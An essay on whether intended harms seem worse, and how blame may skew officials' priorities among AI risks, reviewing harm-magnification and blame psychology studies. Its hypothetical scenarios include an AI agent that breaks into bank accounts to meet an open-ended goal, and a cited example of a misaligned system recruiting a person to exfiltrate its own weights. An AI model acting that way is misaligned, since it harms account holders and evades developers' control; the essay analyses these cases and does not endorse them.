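# Intent, blame and how serious AI harms seem to officials

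## What makes someone a culprit, and which AI dangers have one?

Governments have limited money, staff and legislative time, so officials, meaning elected politicians, civil servants, regulators and judges acting in those roles, have to treat some dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) as more urgent than others. Psychology suggests one possible influence on that ranking. In experiments, people tend to judge the same damage to be greater when someone intended it, a finding called harm magnification, and they look for an agent to blame when something goes wrong. If officials do likewise, a danger with an obvious wrongdoer could draw more attention than an equally harmful danger without one. A terrorist who uses an AI model to design a weapon is an obvious wrongdoer, but it is much less clear whether there is one when an AI system does harm in pursuit of an aim nobody gave it.

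### One loss, four causes

Suppose ten million pounds disappears from several thousand bank accounts over a weekend, and nobody gets the money back. Here are four ways it could have happened.

A criminal directs an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) to break into the accounts and send him the money. The agent follows his instructions.

A man asks an AI agent to make him some money but doesn't say how. The agent works out that the quickest way is to break into bank accounts, and it does so.

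A software company sells banks an AI system for settling payments. The project is behind schedule, so the managers skip the safety tests. A fault that the tests would have caught then sends customers' money where no one can recover it.

Several rival firms sell agents that move people's savings to wherever the interest rate is best. A firm whose agent stops to check each transfer loses customers, so every firm cuts back on checks. One weekend, the agents begin reacting to each other's transfers. Each agent does roughly what its firm built it to do, but the savings pile up in an institution that collapses on Monday.

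Only the criminal and the agent that settled on stealing leave behind anything we would normally call a theft. The word already contains a judgment about intent, which is why "loss" is the safer term when comparing the four. (The agent that steals unasked has a precedent: Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a very similar bank-hacking story to study blame.)

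The criminal's theft is misuse, which is harm that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause. The agent's own theft is misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of goals or means that its developers and users did not want. In this case the agent had an innocent goal but stole to achieve it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) separate the two by asking "which actor, if any, has bad intent". They treat the user as the adversary in misuse and the AI as the adversary in misalignment, because the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include a bias that training has made instinctive and a model that has come to treat some harmful action as good. A system can therefore be misaligned in their sense without having anything much like the guilty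 mind that a criminal court looks for.

The skipped tests are negligence, which means failing to take the care that would have prevented a harm, without intending the harm. Shah and colleagues have no category for this. The nearest is what they call mistakes, where an AI system does damage without realising it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line that needed maintenance. This category describes what the system knew, but not whether the people who deployed it were careless. The word "accident" also leaves open whether anyone was careless. In the online discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter places negligent but unintended events between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's first-named author, replies there that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing for them.

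The savings agents are an example of structural risk, meaning harm that arises from competition or from the interaction of many parties, without any single agent choosing it. The term comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Analysts at the time sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structure as a third category. They objected that the first two draw attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved. Their test is whether changing one agent's behaviour would prevent the harm. Denying a criminal access to the system would prevent the theft, but a savings firm that became more careful would lose its customers to the others, leaving the danger about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking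 what set it off.

According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools available to AI agents, the structural risks of these agents remain mostly theoretical. The crowded savings market is therefore the most speculative of the four stories.

The labels can also overlap, as Shah and colleagues say. They give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which involves both misuse and misalignment.

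### Cause, blame and the word "culprit"

A culprit is an agent whom people hold to have caused a harm and to deserve blame for it, though in everyday speech the word often means anything that caused a harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the Uber self-driving car that killed a person in 2018. Commentators first named the car's brittle vision system as the "culprit". Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The vision system could only have been a culprit in the loose sense of a cause. The engineers could be culprits in the full sense, and if one traces the causes further back, so perhaps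 could the people who put them under pressure.

Intended harm is harm that an agent knowingly chose to bring about, as an end or as a means to something else. The criminal may not wish to make anyone poorer, but he still does intended harm because he takes their money as a means of enriching himself. By the same reasoning, the AI agent that decided to steal also did intended harm, but this depends heavily on whether a machine can knowingly choose anything.

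Carro and Lagnado distinguish intending an action from intending its outcome. The managers meant to skip the tests but did not mean to lose anyone's savings. Many people would still call them culprits. A harm can therefore have a culprit without being intended, so evidence about carelessness cannot be used as evidence about intent.

### Five judgments that people run together

News coverage of any of these weekends would probably mix up five questions: who caused the loss, who is to blame for it, how bad it was, how likely it is to happen again, and what the government should do first. The answer to one can be a poor guide to the others.

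In the criminal's theft, the AI agent caused the loss by making the transfers, but the natural target of blame is the man who gave the orders. The man who only asked for money also prompted a theft, but whether he deserves blame depends on what he could have foreseen.

Perceived severity is how large or bad people judge a harm to be, apart from who is to blame and how likely the harm was. Ten million pounds is missing in all four versions, so anyone who counts only money has to rate them as equally severe. Money may not be the only harm, since a victim of theft can also feel violated or stop trusting banks. A fair comparison has to either count these further harms or hold them constant.

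Harms that attract more blame could easily be less likely to happen again. The police can arrest the criminal, and the company can repair its fault in an afternoon. But a tendency to steal may be present in every copy of the model, and the pressure on the savings firms will remain.

The standard answer to what a government should do first leaves out blame. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence written for policymakers with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. They want institutions to act in proportion to both.

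Some research on AI risk already separates several of these judgments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats a risk's cause separately from its eventual scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 272 experts' answers to three separate questions: how the various AI risks compare in severity, which groups are most exposed to them, and who is mainly responsible for addressing them. Responsibility for addressing a risk also differs from blame. A banking regulator may have a duty to make accounts safer after the theft without having done anything wrong before it.

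### The hypothesis as a chain

Separating these judgments turns the idea that intent explains officials' priorities into a chain of three claims. Intent raises blame, blame raises perceived severity, and perceived severity raises priority. Any one of these could be true while the other two are false.

To show that intent raises blame, researchers need to keep the damage fixed, vary whether anyone meant it, and ask about blame separately from causation. That intent raises blame is the least surprising of the claims when applied to humans, but applying it to an AI also requires that people see the system as having intentions.

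Showing that blame makes a harm seem more severe requires more evidence. People have to judge the damage itself to be greater when the stated loss is identical. Researchers then have to rule out that respondents were counting other harms, such as fear or lost trust, or thinking about the next theft instead of this one. The effect could also run the other way, because a person who already thinks a loss is enormous may look for someone to blame. The two ratings would then rise together even though blame had no effect on severity. Measuring both in the same people at the same moment can't show which came first, so researchers have to vary the blame while keeping the damage and its other features the same.

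The last step, from perceived severity to priority, needs evidence about officials, who have advisers, legal duties and budgets that volunteers in an experiment do not. The effect of intent on perceived severity must also be large enough to outweigh differences in likelihood. For example, an official might give the criminal's theft a 10% chance of recurring in a given year and the savings collapse a 30% chance (the figures are invented). If each would cost ten million pounds, the expected losses are one million and three million. For this official to put the criminal first on grounds of severity alone, the theft would have to seem more than three times as bad as the collapse. A tendency to see intended harm as somewhat worse would change the order of dangers with nearly equal expected losses, but not of these two.

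Intent can also raise a danger's priority without making it seem more severe. A thief tries again, and adapts when banks improve their locks. Shah and colleagues note that a bad actor may put far more effort into misusing a model than its testers did, whereas ordinary engineering practice, such as testing, can drastically reduce risks that have no adversary behind them. An official who worries more about the criminal for this reason is judging how likely the harm is and how hard it is to defend against, and that judgement may be sound.

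Governments may also favour problems they know how to act on. Police, courts and prisons already exist to deal with criminals. Fixing the savings market would take rules that bind all the firms at once, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe say the usual obstacle to such rules is that regulators lack resources and competence. In the DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks because a developer can do little about them alone, and mistakes because they think severe harm from them is much less likely. Neither reason involves blame. Shah and colleagues are company researchers, not officials, but a ministry could reason the same way, so officials might put misuse at the top of their list for practical reasons rather than because it has a culprit.

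### Where a misaligned AI could drop out

The agent that decided to steal might never enter the chain, because people may not describe what it did as a choice. Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they count loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, as a malfunction. Their glossary defines a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. That definition fits the theft well enough, since nobody wanted it, but it fits a broken cash machine equally well, and nobody thinks a cash machine has motives.

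The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* describes how the political scientist Deborah Stone sorts the causal stories people tell about public problems into accidental, intentional, inadvertent and mechanical ones. Mechanical causes include things that have "no will of their own" but that humans have designed, programmed or trained. The chapter's example is the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018. Someone sent the alert by mistake, and officials blamed a flaw in the alert system for the delay in correcting it. An official who explains the stealing agent's behavior in the same way can treat the theft as a fault to correct, without identifying a culprit.

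Even if people accept that the agent chose to steal, they may still feel that blaming software is pointless, since it has no reputation to lose and may feel nothing if someone switches it off. They would then blame the man who asked for money or the company that built the agent. Neither intended the theft, and at most they were careless, so people would treat the case as negligence, which does less than intent to make a harm seem serious.

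Sometimes there may be no human to blame. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes agents that keep operating after their owner has died, or whose controllers hide behind anonymous shell companies. It proposes making the AI itself legally accountable, possibly as a legal person. The state could then take legal action against the AI, but people would not necessarily feel that it deserved the blame.

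The later steps can fail too. People might blame the agent on a questionnaire without feeling the anger that makes a loss seem larger. Officials might consider the theft as bad as any other and still give it low priority, because they think it is unlikely to happen again or expect the developer to deal with it.

If people see the agent as a culprit, its theft of ten million pounds should seem to them about as bad as the criminal's theft of the same amount, and worse than losing that amount because of the skipped tests. If they see it as faulty equipment, its theft should seem about as bad as the loss from the skipped tests, and the official response should resemble a product recall.

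## Does the same harm seem worse when someone meant it?

The central experiments on harm magnification come from *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), by Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske, two psychologists at Princeton University. In each study, everyone read about the same loss, but some learned that someone had meant it and others that nobody had. They then estimated how much harm it did.

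### The pay cut

In the first study, people read about a company that shares its profits with its staff. The chief executive makes a bad investment, and everyone loses part of their pay. Half the readers learned that he had expected the investment to do well. The other half learned that he had made a bad investment on purpose, because he thought losing money would make the staff work harder.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Budgets and Biases*, a column about the research, lists what the employees went through in both versions: worry about debts, postponed family holidays and dips in their credit ratings. The employees never learned that the investment was bad or that the executive had meant it to fail. If they had known that their boss had cheated them, they would have had something extra to be upset about. Readers could then have correctly counted that as additional harm, and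 the study would have proved little.

Eighty people rated the harm from 0 to 100. According to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, those who read the deliberate version gave ratings 39 percent higher.

The 39 percent difference is hard to interpret because points on a scale like this don't stand for any fixed amount of suffering. If the honest mistake had scored 50 on average (an invented figure), the deliberate one would have scored about 70. Some readers may have thought that the employees suffered more. Others may have thought the executive was a scoundrel and used the only scale they had to express it, which is harder to do with an estimate in dollars.

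### The town without water

In another story, a river that farmers rely on runs dry and their crops fail. Some readers learned that a landowner had deliberately diverted the water. All the readers then saw the same seven costs in quick succession, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for lost crops, and had to give the total.

The true total was $2,862. Readers who weren't told of a deliberate act gave an average of $2,753, which is $109 too low. Readers who knew about the landowner gave an average of $5,120, which is $2,258, or 79 percent, too high.

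Only 55 people took part, so each version had roughly 27 readers if the split was even. In a group that small, one person who typed an extra zero after the right answer would raise the average by more than $900, and two or three such slips would produce the entire gap. But Ames and Fiske then repeated the experiment, paying people to be accurate, and the overestimate persisted. Typing errors would be unlikely to raise the same group's average both times.

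The second round also addressed the possibility that readers might have inflated the total to punish the landowner. American courts distinguish compensatory damages, which cover what the victim lost, from punitive damages, which punish the wrongdoer. Ames and Fiske gave people one space for the sum of the costs and another for punitive damages, according to *Intent to Harm*, the Association for Psychological Science's press release on the paper. Readers could now punish the landowner without changing the sum, but they still overstated it.

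Accounts of the study differ on what the comparison group read. Scientific American describes a man who diverted the river by accident. The press release, which quotes Ames and Fiske at length, describes a drought, as do the association's column and *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), a blog post on the paper. The blog post adds that nobody could analyse blame in this story because no person was responsible for the weather. A drought is therefore much more likely.

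If the unintended version was a drought, the two versions differed in more than intent, because only one involved a human wrongdoer. A third group, reading about a landowner who blocked the river through carelessness, would have shown how much of the $2,258 came from the man's intent and how much from having someone to blame. The pay cut comparison avoids this problem because the same executive makes the same investment in both versions, but its measure is vaguer. The looser river comparison is still informative for AI, because a criminal's theft and a collapse that no single firm chose also differ both in intent and in whether there is a wrongdoer to blame.

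The speed of the list probably matters too. Few people can add seven figures shown in quick succession, so most readers must have been partly guessing, and a guess can be influenced by a general feeling about how bad the whole event was. With the list on paper and a calculator, both groups would presumably have reached $2,862. Officials reading an invoice for damage already done should be fairly safe from this error, but those asked what an AI-assisted attack might cost in 2030 have to guess, much as the readers did.

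*Making the Bad Seem Worse* also points out that people exaggerated the damage when it was deliberate but did not play it down when a drought caused it. An official with the same bias would therefore not think an unintended AI harm was trivial. That harm would lose out only when it had to compete with a deliberate one for money.

### Is blame what does it?

Ames and Fiske think that people who want to punish someone exaggerate the damage to build a case against him. To test this, they measured what they call blame motivation, the desire to blame a person, condemn him morally and punish him, in studies where the same person caused the harm whether or not he meant to. They report in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* that blame motivation "fully mediated" the effect of intent on perceived harm.

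Mediation is a claim about how three measurements fit together. Call the whole effect of intent on the harm ratings *c*, and the effect of intent on blame *a*. The analyst then predicts the harm ratings from intent and blame together. That gives *b*, the amount by which harm ratings rise with each extra point of blame among people who read the same version, and *c′*, whatever effect of intent remains once blame is in the equation. In the simplest case,

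*c* = *c′* + *a* × *b*

Suppose intent raises harm ratings by 20 points and blame by 4 points, and each point of blame goes with 5 points of harm (again, invented figures). Then *a* × *b* is 4 × 5 = 20, which is the whole effect, so *c′* is zero. Full mediation means *c′* is too small to tell apart from zero.

The weak part is *b*, because Ames and Fiske decided who read about a deliberate harm but not how much each reader blamed the executive. The figure for *b* shows only that people who blamed him more also saw more harm. The equation would look the same if severity influenced blame instead, and much the same if some people give high marks to everything when they are indignant. In samples of this size, a *c′* that can't be told apart from zero could still be fairly large.

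Researchers could vary blame directly by telling half the readers that the landowner had already gone to prison, which might satisfy their wish to see him punished. If those readers then gave lower estimates of the damage, the evidence that blame affects the estimates would be much stronger.

Two years later, Ames and Fiske examined whether people want to blame or merely recognise that someone is blameworthy. *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* (2015) used methods from research on animals, whose motives can't be studied by questionnaire. The first experiment ruled out an alternative explanation for the earlier results. When people were then given a choice of tasks, those who had read about an intended harm were more likely to choose blaming, condemning and punishing over other appealing tasks. A further experiment measured how much effort people put into blaming,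 how fast they did it and how long they kept it up, and all three measures also indicated a stronger desire to blame when the harm was intended.

This is good evidence that intent makes people want to blame someone, and better evidence than a rating on a numbered scale. It is much weaker evidence that wanting to blame someone makes the harm seem worse, because intent could lead people both to blame someone and to overestimate the damage without one causing the other.

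At least one rival explanation does not involve blame. Gonzalez, Jung and Critcher found in *Responsibility Amplifies Empathic Forecasts* that people expect an act to cause stronger feelings in others when somebody chose it than when it happened at random. In their first study, the act was showing someone a video, and the effect appeared for unpleasant videos and also for pleasant ones, which nobody deserves blame for choosing. Readers of the pay-cut story may likewise have assumed that chosen acts affect people more strongly, even though the employees in the story did not know that anyone had chosen anything.

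Intent may also change how people see the victim. Scientific American describes experiments by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania about Ann, a patient in a persistent vegetative state whose nurse cuts off her food supply. Readers credited Ann with more mental capacity when the nurse did it on purpose than when she did it by accident. If employees also seem more sensitive once someone has wronged them, people would rate the harm to them higher. Neither explanation fits the river case well, though, because it involved seven prices and no one's feelings.

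### Intended harm can really hurt more

Gray and Wegner (2008), in *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, studied victims instead of onlookers. Each participant had a partner who was secretly working for the researchers, and the two went into separate rooms. The tasks included judging musical pitches and rating the discomfort of electric shocks to the wrist. The researchers had already set the voltage to a level that each participant found very uncomfortable.

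The partner appeared to choose which task the other person would do. In one group, the partner chose the shocks. In the other, the partner chose the pitches, but the person knew that the equipment had swapped the choices and that the partner didn't realise they were delivering shocks. On a seven-point scale, people rated the pain of the intended shocks at 3.62 and the unintended ones at 3.00. The unintended shocks also hurt less as the session went on, as repeated pain normally does, but the pain of the intended shocks did not fade.

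Gray and Wegner analysed the answers of only 43 people, and a difference that large would turn up by chance about 3 times in 100 if intent had no effect. Also, as far as the participants knew, a partner who chose the pitches had been trying to spare them. Some of the difference might therefore come from a kind intention making the shocks hurt less, rather than a cruel one making them hurt more. A group whose shocks nobody had chosen would have helped to separate these effects, but the researchers used such shocks only in the practice rounds, where the groups did not differ.

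Still, the result makes it hard to treat every instance of harm magnification as an error. If an intended shock hurts more, an onlooker who rates it as worse is right. An onlooker is also right to count the extra distress that a theft causes its victims. Researchers can't easily tell this accuracy from exaggeration using ratings of overall harm. They can in the river study, because its readers had to report only seven listed prices.

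### Harm as a means

The chief executive did not want anyone to suffer, but used the loss of pay to make people work harder. The landowner diverted the river to ruin the crops. Both stories produced the effect, so it does not require malice. It is enough that someone chose the harm because it served another purpose.

The AI agent that stole because a man had asked it for money also did harm as a means to an end. Ames and Fiske's first study gives some reason to expect the theft to seem worse than an equal loss from skipped safety tests, but only if people see the theft as a real choice by the agent. The condition matters because the study's participants were thinking about a man.

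The two stories can't be used to tell whether harm as an end seems worse than harm as a means, because one used a scale from 0 to 100, the other used dollars, and their comparison groups differed. Research on blame suggests that prejudice can affect how people judge partial intent. In *Observers’ motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors’ intent*, Staples and Plaks (2024) gave 1,451 people stories about a killing and separately varied whether the killer had the end in mind and whether he had the means in mind. When only one of these was present, people judged him more harshly if he belonged to a racial or political group that they stigmatised. The study measured condemnation, not perceived severity, and all the killers were human. But if the same holds for machines, a person's existing dislike of AI could determine how he interprets an ambiguous case.

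Many of the harms that people fear from AI are what philosophers call foreseen side effects, which an agent expects but doesn't seek as an end or use as a means. For example, a system might divert a river to cool its computers, knowing that the farms downstream will fail. It doesn't need the farms to fail, since the river would cool its computers just as well if the farmers had another source of water. Neither the executive's case nor the landowner's is an example of this.

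The nearest evidence comes from thought experiments about a runaway trolley that will kill several people. In the "switch" version, someone can turn it onto another track, where it will kill one person as a side effect. In the "footbridge" version, someone can stop it only by pushing a man into its path, so harming him is the means. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of this research, reports that people found harmful actions least acceptable when the actor intended the harm and used personal force against the victim. If people object less to side effects, and if blame is what makes harm seem worse, then the crops ruined by the cooling system should seem less damaged than crops someone ruined on purpose. This is a guess, because the studies measured what people find acceptable, and a direct test would need to ask how bad the damage was.

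### Isn't it sensible to care about intent?

Unlike a drought, a hostile landowner or a thief can adapt and try again, so one could argue that people in these studies are behaving reasonably.

Research on moral judgment gives this some support. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, argues that when people judge someone's character, they rely heavily on intentions, desires and motives because these help predict how the person will behave elsewhere. People can therefore approve of an act and still think badly of whoever did it. For example, they may accept that killing one person to save several is right, but dislike someone who *wanted* to kill the one. They also think worse of a chief executive who asks for a marble table engraved with his own likeness than of one who asks for a cash bonus, though they regard neither request as wrong. Presumably they take the request for the table as a sign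 of what he will ask for next. Ames and Fiske (2015) similarly connect the response to intent with "social prediction and control".

A difference in how likely two harms are to happen again can justify giving one much higher priority, even if they were equally large. Suppose an AI-assisted theft and a software fault each cost a bank ten million pounds. The bank has repaired the fault and puts the chance of a repeat next year at 5%. The thief is still free, so the bank puts the chance of another theft at 20%. The expected loss is half a million pounds from the fault and two million from theft. An official can therefore be right to worry four times as much about the thief without thinking that losing ten million pounds to theft is worse than losing it to a fault.

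If the official also feels the theft was twice as bad, his figure for it rises from two million to four million. He has counted the thief's intent twice, once in the chance of a repeat and once in the size of the loss. Some of the increase might be legitimate if it stood for distress or lost trust, but then he ought to be able to name those harms and put a number on them.

The readers of the river story have no such defence. They were adding up costs the farmers had already incurred, and the landowner's future plans could not change any of the seven prices. If he diverted the river again, the new costs would be counted separately. Readers who wanted to deter him could enter punitive damages in a separate space, and Ames and Fiske were paying people to get the sum right. The most a defender can claim is that attending to intent is a good habit that causes errors on this task, which may well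 be true, but the answer is still $2,258 too high.

The argument from prediction also applies to AI systems that nobody would blame. An agent that stole in pursuit of a goal might look for a way around its repair, which a faulty payment system will not do, and this is true whether or not the agent has anything like a guilty mind. Officials could reasonably put the agent above the faulty system on their list without blaming the agent.

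### How far to trust the finding

Other researchers, using quite different materials, have also found that intent raises ratings of harm. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and people without legal training read about harmful actions and rated them from 1 to 9. The researchers matched the deliberate and accidental cases to cover an equivalent range of harm, but participants rated the deliberate ones higher, and the effect was very large. However, participants were asked how harmful the person's *action* was, so their ratings may reflect their opinion of the action as well as of the damage.

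*The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* reports a similar result for people who adopt something from another group's culture. Perceived harm averaged 4.49 when the person had a negative intent, 2.99 when readers learned nothing about intent, and 2.32 when the intent was positive. So good intentions may make a harm seem smaller, just as bad ones make it seem larger. The river study could not have shown the effect of good intentions because nobody in it meant well. That effect could matter for AI companies, which generally describe their intentions as good. But cultural appropriation has no agreed amount of damage, so someone who thinks intent is part of what makes it harmful has not miscalculated the harm.

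Neither of these is a direct replication, in which researchers repeat the original procedure with new people. Ames and Fiske's repeat with payment comes closer, but their laboratory also made the original claim. A separate team could repeat the river study at little cost, with several hundred people and a careless landowner as a third version. That would provide stronger evidence than any argument about the first 55 people.

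The field's replication record is a reason for caution. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues repeated studies from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, the period in which both of Ames and Fiske's papers came out. Most of the repeats were large enough to be almost certain of detecting an effect of the original size. The repeats found a statistically significant result in the same direction for 49.3% of the papers and for 55.1% of the 274 separate claims. Where Tyner and colleagues could compare effect sizes, the median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the repeats.

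Roughly even odds of replicating are a starting point for an unfamiliar paper from those years. Harm magnification probably deserves better odds, because it has appeared in ratings and in dollar amounts, with and without payment, and in other researchers' studies of rather different subjects. But small studies should sometimes miss even a real effect, so some negative results may have gone unreported, a problem Tyner and colleagues list among the popular explanations for failed replications. The effect seems more likely to exist than to be as large as 39 or 79 percent.

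Ames and Fiske suggest that their finding may be one reason why policymakers spend heavily on preventing murder and terrorism, but their evidence comes from volunteers reading short stories. How much the finding could explain about officials also depends on the size of the effect. In the invented comparison between the criminal's theft and the savings collapse, the theft had to seem more than three times as bad for severity alone to put it first. The diverted river seemed only 1.86 times as costly as the drought. As a crude guide, if these effects shrank by as much as the typical one that Tyner and colleagues tested, the ratio for the river would drop to about 1.36 and the 39 percent for the pay cut to about 16. Effects of that size could still reverse the order of two dangers whose expected losses were within a tenth of each other.

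## Why do people look for someone to blame?

Ames and Fiske traced harm magnification to a wish to blame, which leaves open where that wish comes from and whom people blame. Psychologists have several explanations, four of which lead to different expectations about an AI that does harm by itself. Three deal only with blame, while the fourth, the theory of dyadic morality, also makes a direct claim about how severe a harm seems.

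### A wrongdoer and a victim

According to the theory of dyadic (two-party) morality, people have a rough mental template of a wrong, in which an agent who acts intentionally causes damage to a victim who can suffer. The better an event fits the template, the more wrong it seems, much as a robin seems more of a bird than an ostrich does. A chief executive hitting a two-year-old fits very well, while a toddler squashing an ant hardly fits at all, because people don't think toddlers can plan much or ants can feel much.

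When supporters of the theory asked 100 people online for the first morally wrong act that came to mind, more than 90 percent gave one with a wrongdoer and a victim, such as murder or theft. That could reflect which wrongs people hear about most. A better test used a made-up verb, "gish". People reading under time pressure condemned John more if he "intentionally gished" Mary than if he did it accidentally, and more if Mary cried than if she laughed. Since "gish" means nothing, they can only have been reacting to the intention and the suffering.

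According to the theory, people who see part of the template also tend to fill in the rest, which its supporters call dyadic completion. When people see suffering with no obvious cause, they look for an agent, which would explain why they blame companies, God and even animals for accidents and natural disasters. They also find victims for offences that have no obvious victim. In one experiment, people who had just read about an offence such as burning an American flag judged unrelated injuries to be more painful. They did not find Chinese characters any more unpleasant, so a bad mood is an unlikely explanation.

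The flag experiment supports the claim that moral condemnation can make damage seem worse, because the flag had nothing to do with the injuries. In other cases the theory's definition of harm is a problem, because it counts something as harm only if an intentional agent did it. Suppose a town's water turns out to contain poisonous levels of arsenic 30 years after a mine closed. The arsenic could make people equally ill whether it was natural or came from the mining company's misconduct, but the theory would call it "harm" only if it came from the company. If intent is part of what harm means, then intended damage is more harmful by definition, but that definition can't explain why people got the sum wrong when they added up a farming town's losses.

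Dyadic completion also complicates the idea that officials neglect structural risks because those risks have no culprit. If people supply missing culprits, depositors would presumably soon blame a bank or a regulator for the savings collapse. But people start looking for a culprit when someone has suffered, and a collapse that hasn't happened yet has no victims. An official planning for 2030 might therefore see no culprit in a danger, even if people would find several soon after it struck.

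### When the wish to blame comes first

The psychologist Mark Alicke thinks that people often start wanting to blame someone before they have worked out what that person did. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, distinguishes three kinds of control that people consider when they assign blame:

- *Volitional behaviour control* is whether the person freely chose to act. Someone having an epileptic seizure has almost none.
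- *Causal control* is how far the person's behaviour, as opposed to anything else, produced the outcome.
- *Volitional outcome control* is whether the person wanted and foresaw the outcome, and whether it came about as expected.

The criminal who empties the bank accounts has all three kinds of control. The managers who skipped the safety tests had much less volitional outcome control, because they didn't want the loss and may not have foreseen it.

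People believe they should base blame on the facts. But they also have immediate feelings about the people involved, and Alicke argues that they then review the evidence in a way that favours blaming the person they like least. They may exaggerate that person's control, accept weaker proof, or look for facts that support blaming them. He calls this blame validation. In his view, blame is the default, and people often don't adjust it enough when they hear an excuse.

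An earlier experiment, reported in *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992), illustrates his idea. In it, 174 students read about John, who was driving at about 40 miles per hour in a 30 zone when he hit another car and injured its driver. Half the students read that John was rushing home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and the other half read that he was rushing home to hide a vial of cocaine. Each story also included another cause of the crash, either oil on the road, a branch covering a stop sign, or another driver who ignored a stop sign.

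When John was hiding the present, 43 of 87 students named him as the primary cause of the crash, compared with 69 of 87 when he was hiding the cocaine. The vial of cocaine was at his house and had no part in the collision. When the other driver had ignored a stop sign, 8 of 29 students named John if he was hiding the present, and 17 of 29 if he was hiding the cocaine.

Having to pick a single cause probably exaggerated the effect. When the students rated how much John caused the crash from 0 to 10, the averages were much closer, at 5.70 for the present and 6.50 for the cocaine. The money they awarded the injured driver averaged roughly $20,600 and $22,900, but Alicke reports only that the other cause of the crash affected the awards. An award is an imperfect measure of severity because it also reflects fault. Still, John's bad motive clearly changed who people thought was responsible, and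 there is little sign that it changed what they thought the injuries were worth. A misused AI might likewise draw blame away from a careless bank without making the loss seem larger.

Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, suggests a more charitable explanation. Someone who leaves cocaine lying around may well be a more reckless driver, so the students could have been drawing a reasonable conclusion. Guglielmo also discusses four studies in which a man kills an intruder who turns out to be either a dangerous criminal or his daughter's boyfriend. If Alicke is right, the worse outcome should increase blame directly. If people reason their way to blame, it should increase blame by making the man seem more negligent. The effect through negligence appeared in all four studies, with an average correlation of 0.42. The direct effect was statistically significant in only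 one, with an average of 0.17.

Guglielmo helped develop a rival theory, so he has a stake in this. The numbers also can't show why people thought the man was negligent. They may have inferred negligence from the outcome, or may have wanted a reason to condemn him, as Alicke would expect.

Some judgments that look like blame validation don't require any ill will. In three experiments, *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* found that participants judged a person who knew something relevant to an outcome to be more of a cause of it than someone who did the same thing in ignorance, even when nobody had bad intentions or did anything immoral. The person's knowledge made it easier for participants to imagine a different outcome. If the same is true of companies, a developer that had found signs of stealing in its model would seem to be more of a cause of a later theft than one that never looked.

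### Cause, intent and duty

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes a more orderly process, called the path model. As Guglielmo explains it, people first notice that something bad has happened, then ask whether an agent caused it. If so, they ask whether the agent did it intentionally.

If the act was intentional, people want to know the agent's reasons, because a man who breaks a car window to rescue a child deserves less blame than one who does it to steal a bag. If the act was unintentional, people ask whether the agent had a duty to prevent the harm and was able to. The managers had a duty to test their payment system and could have done so, so on this account they can receive a great deal of blame.

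Guglielmo and Malle (2017), in *Information-Acquisition Processes in Moral Judgments of Blame*, studied what people want to know after hearing about a bad event. According to Guglielmo's review, participants sought information in the order the model predicts, even under strong time pressure. This counts against the idea that people in a hurry assign blame without first seeking information. It doesn't rule out Alicke's account, because people can ask the right questions in the right order and still judge the answers unfairly. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a response to Malle and his co-authors, argues that the influence may run in both directions and that people may repeat the process.

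*Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* points out that blame can also harm the critic and the community as well as the accused, so communities expect people to justify it with evidence. A minister who publicly blames a company for what its AI did will probably face more demands for evidence than a volunteer filling in a questionnaire. Officials' public statements may therefore be more cautious than their first reactions.

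### Judging the act and judging the damage

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) introduces a puzzle about moral luck with the example of two men who drink at the same bar, drive home on icy roads and lose control of their cars. One hits a tree, and the other hits a girl playing in the snow. In Massachusetts at the time, the first driver could expect a $250 fine and the second at least two and a half years in prison, although they had behaved equally badly.

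Cushman's explanation is that "how wrong was it?" and "how much blame does he deserve?" are different questions. In one of his stories, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. Cushman varied whether she wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she believed the welding would burn it, and whether it did, which makes eight versions. He did the same with seven other situations. One group of 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was, and another 160 rated how much blame the person deserved. He then calculated how much of the variation in the ratings each factor accounted for:

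| | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| What the person believed would happen | 62% | 50% |
| What the person wanted to happen | 21% | 13% |
| Whether the harm happened | 3% | 22% |

Random error and interactions between the factors account for the rest. The outcome hardly affected how wrong people judged the act to be, but it substantially affected how much blame they assigned. They also assigned a little blame when the person who caused the harm neither wanted nor expected it.

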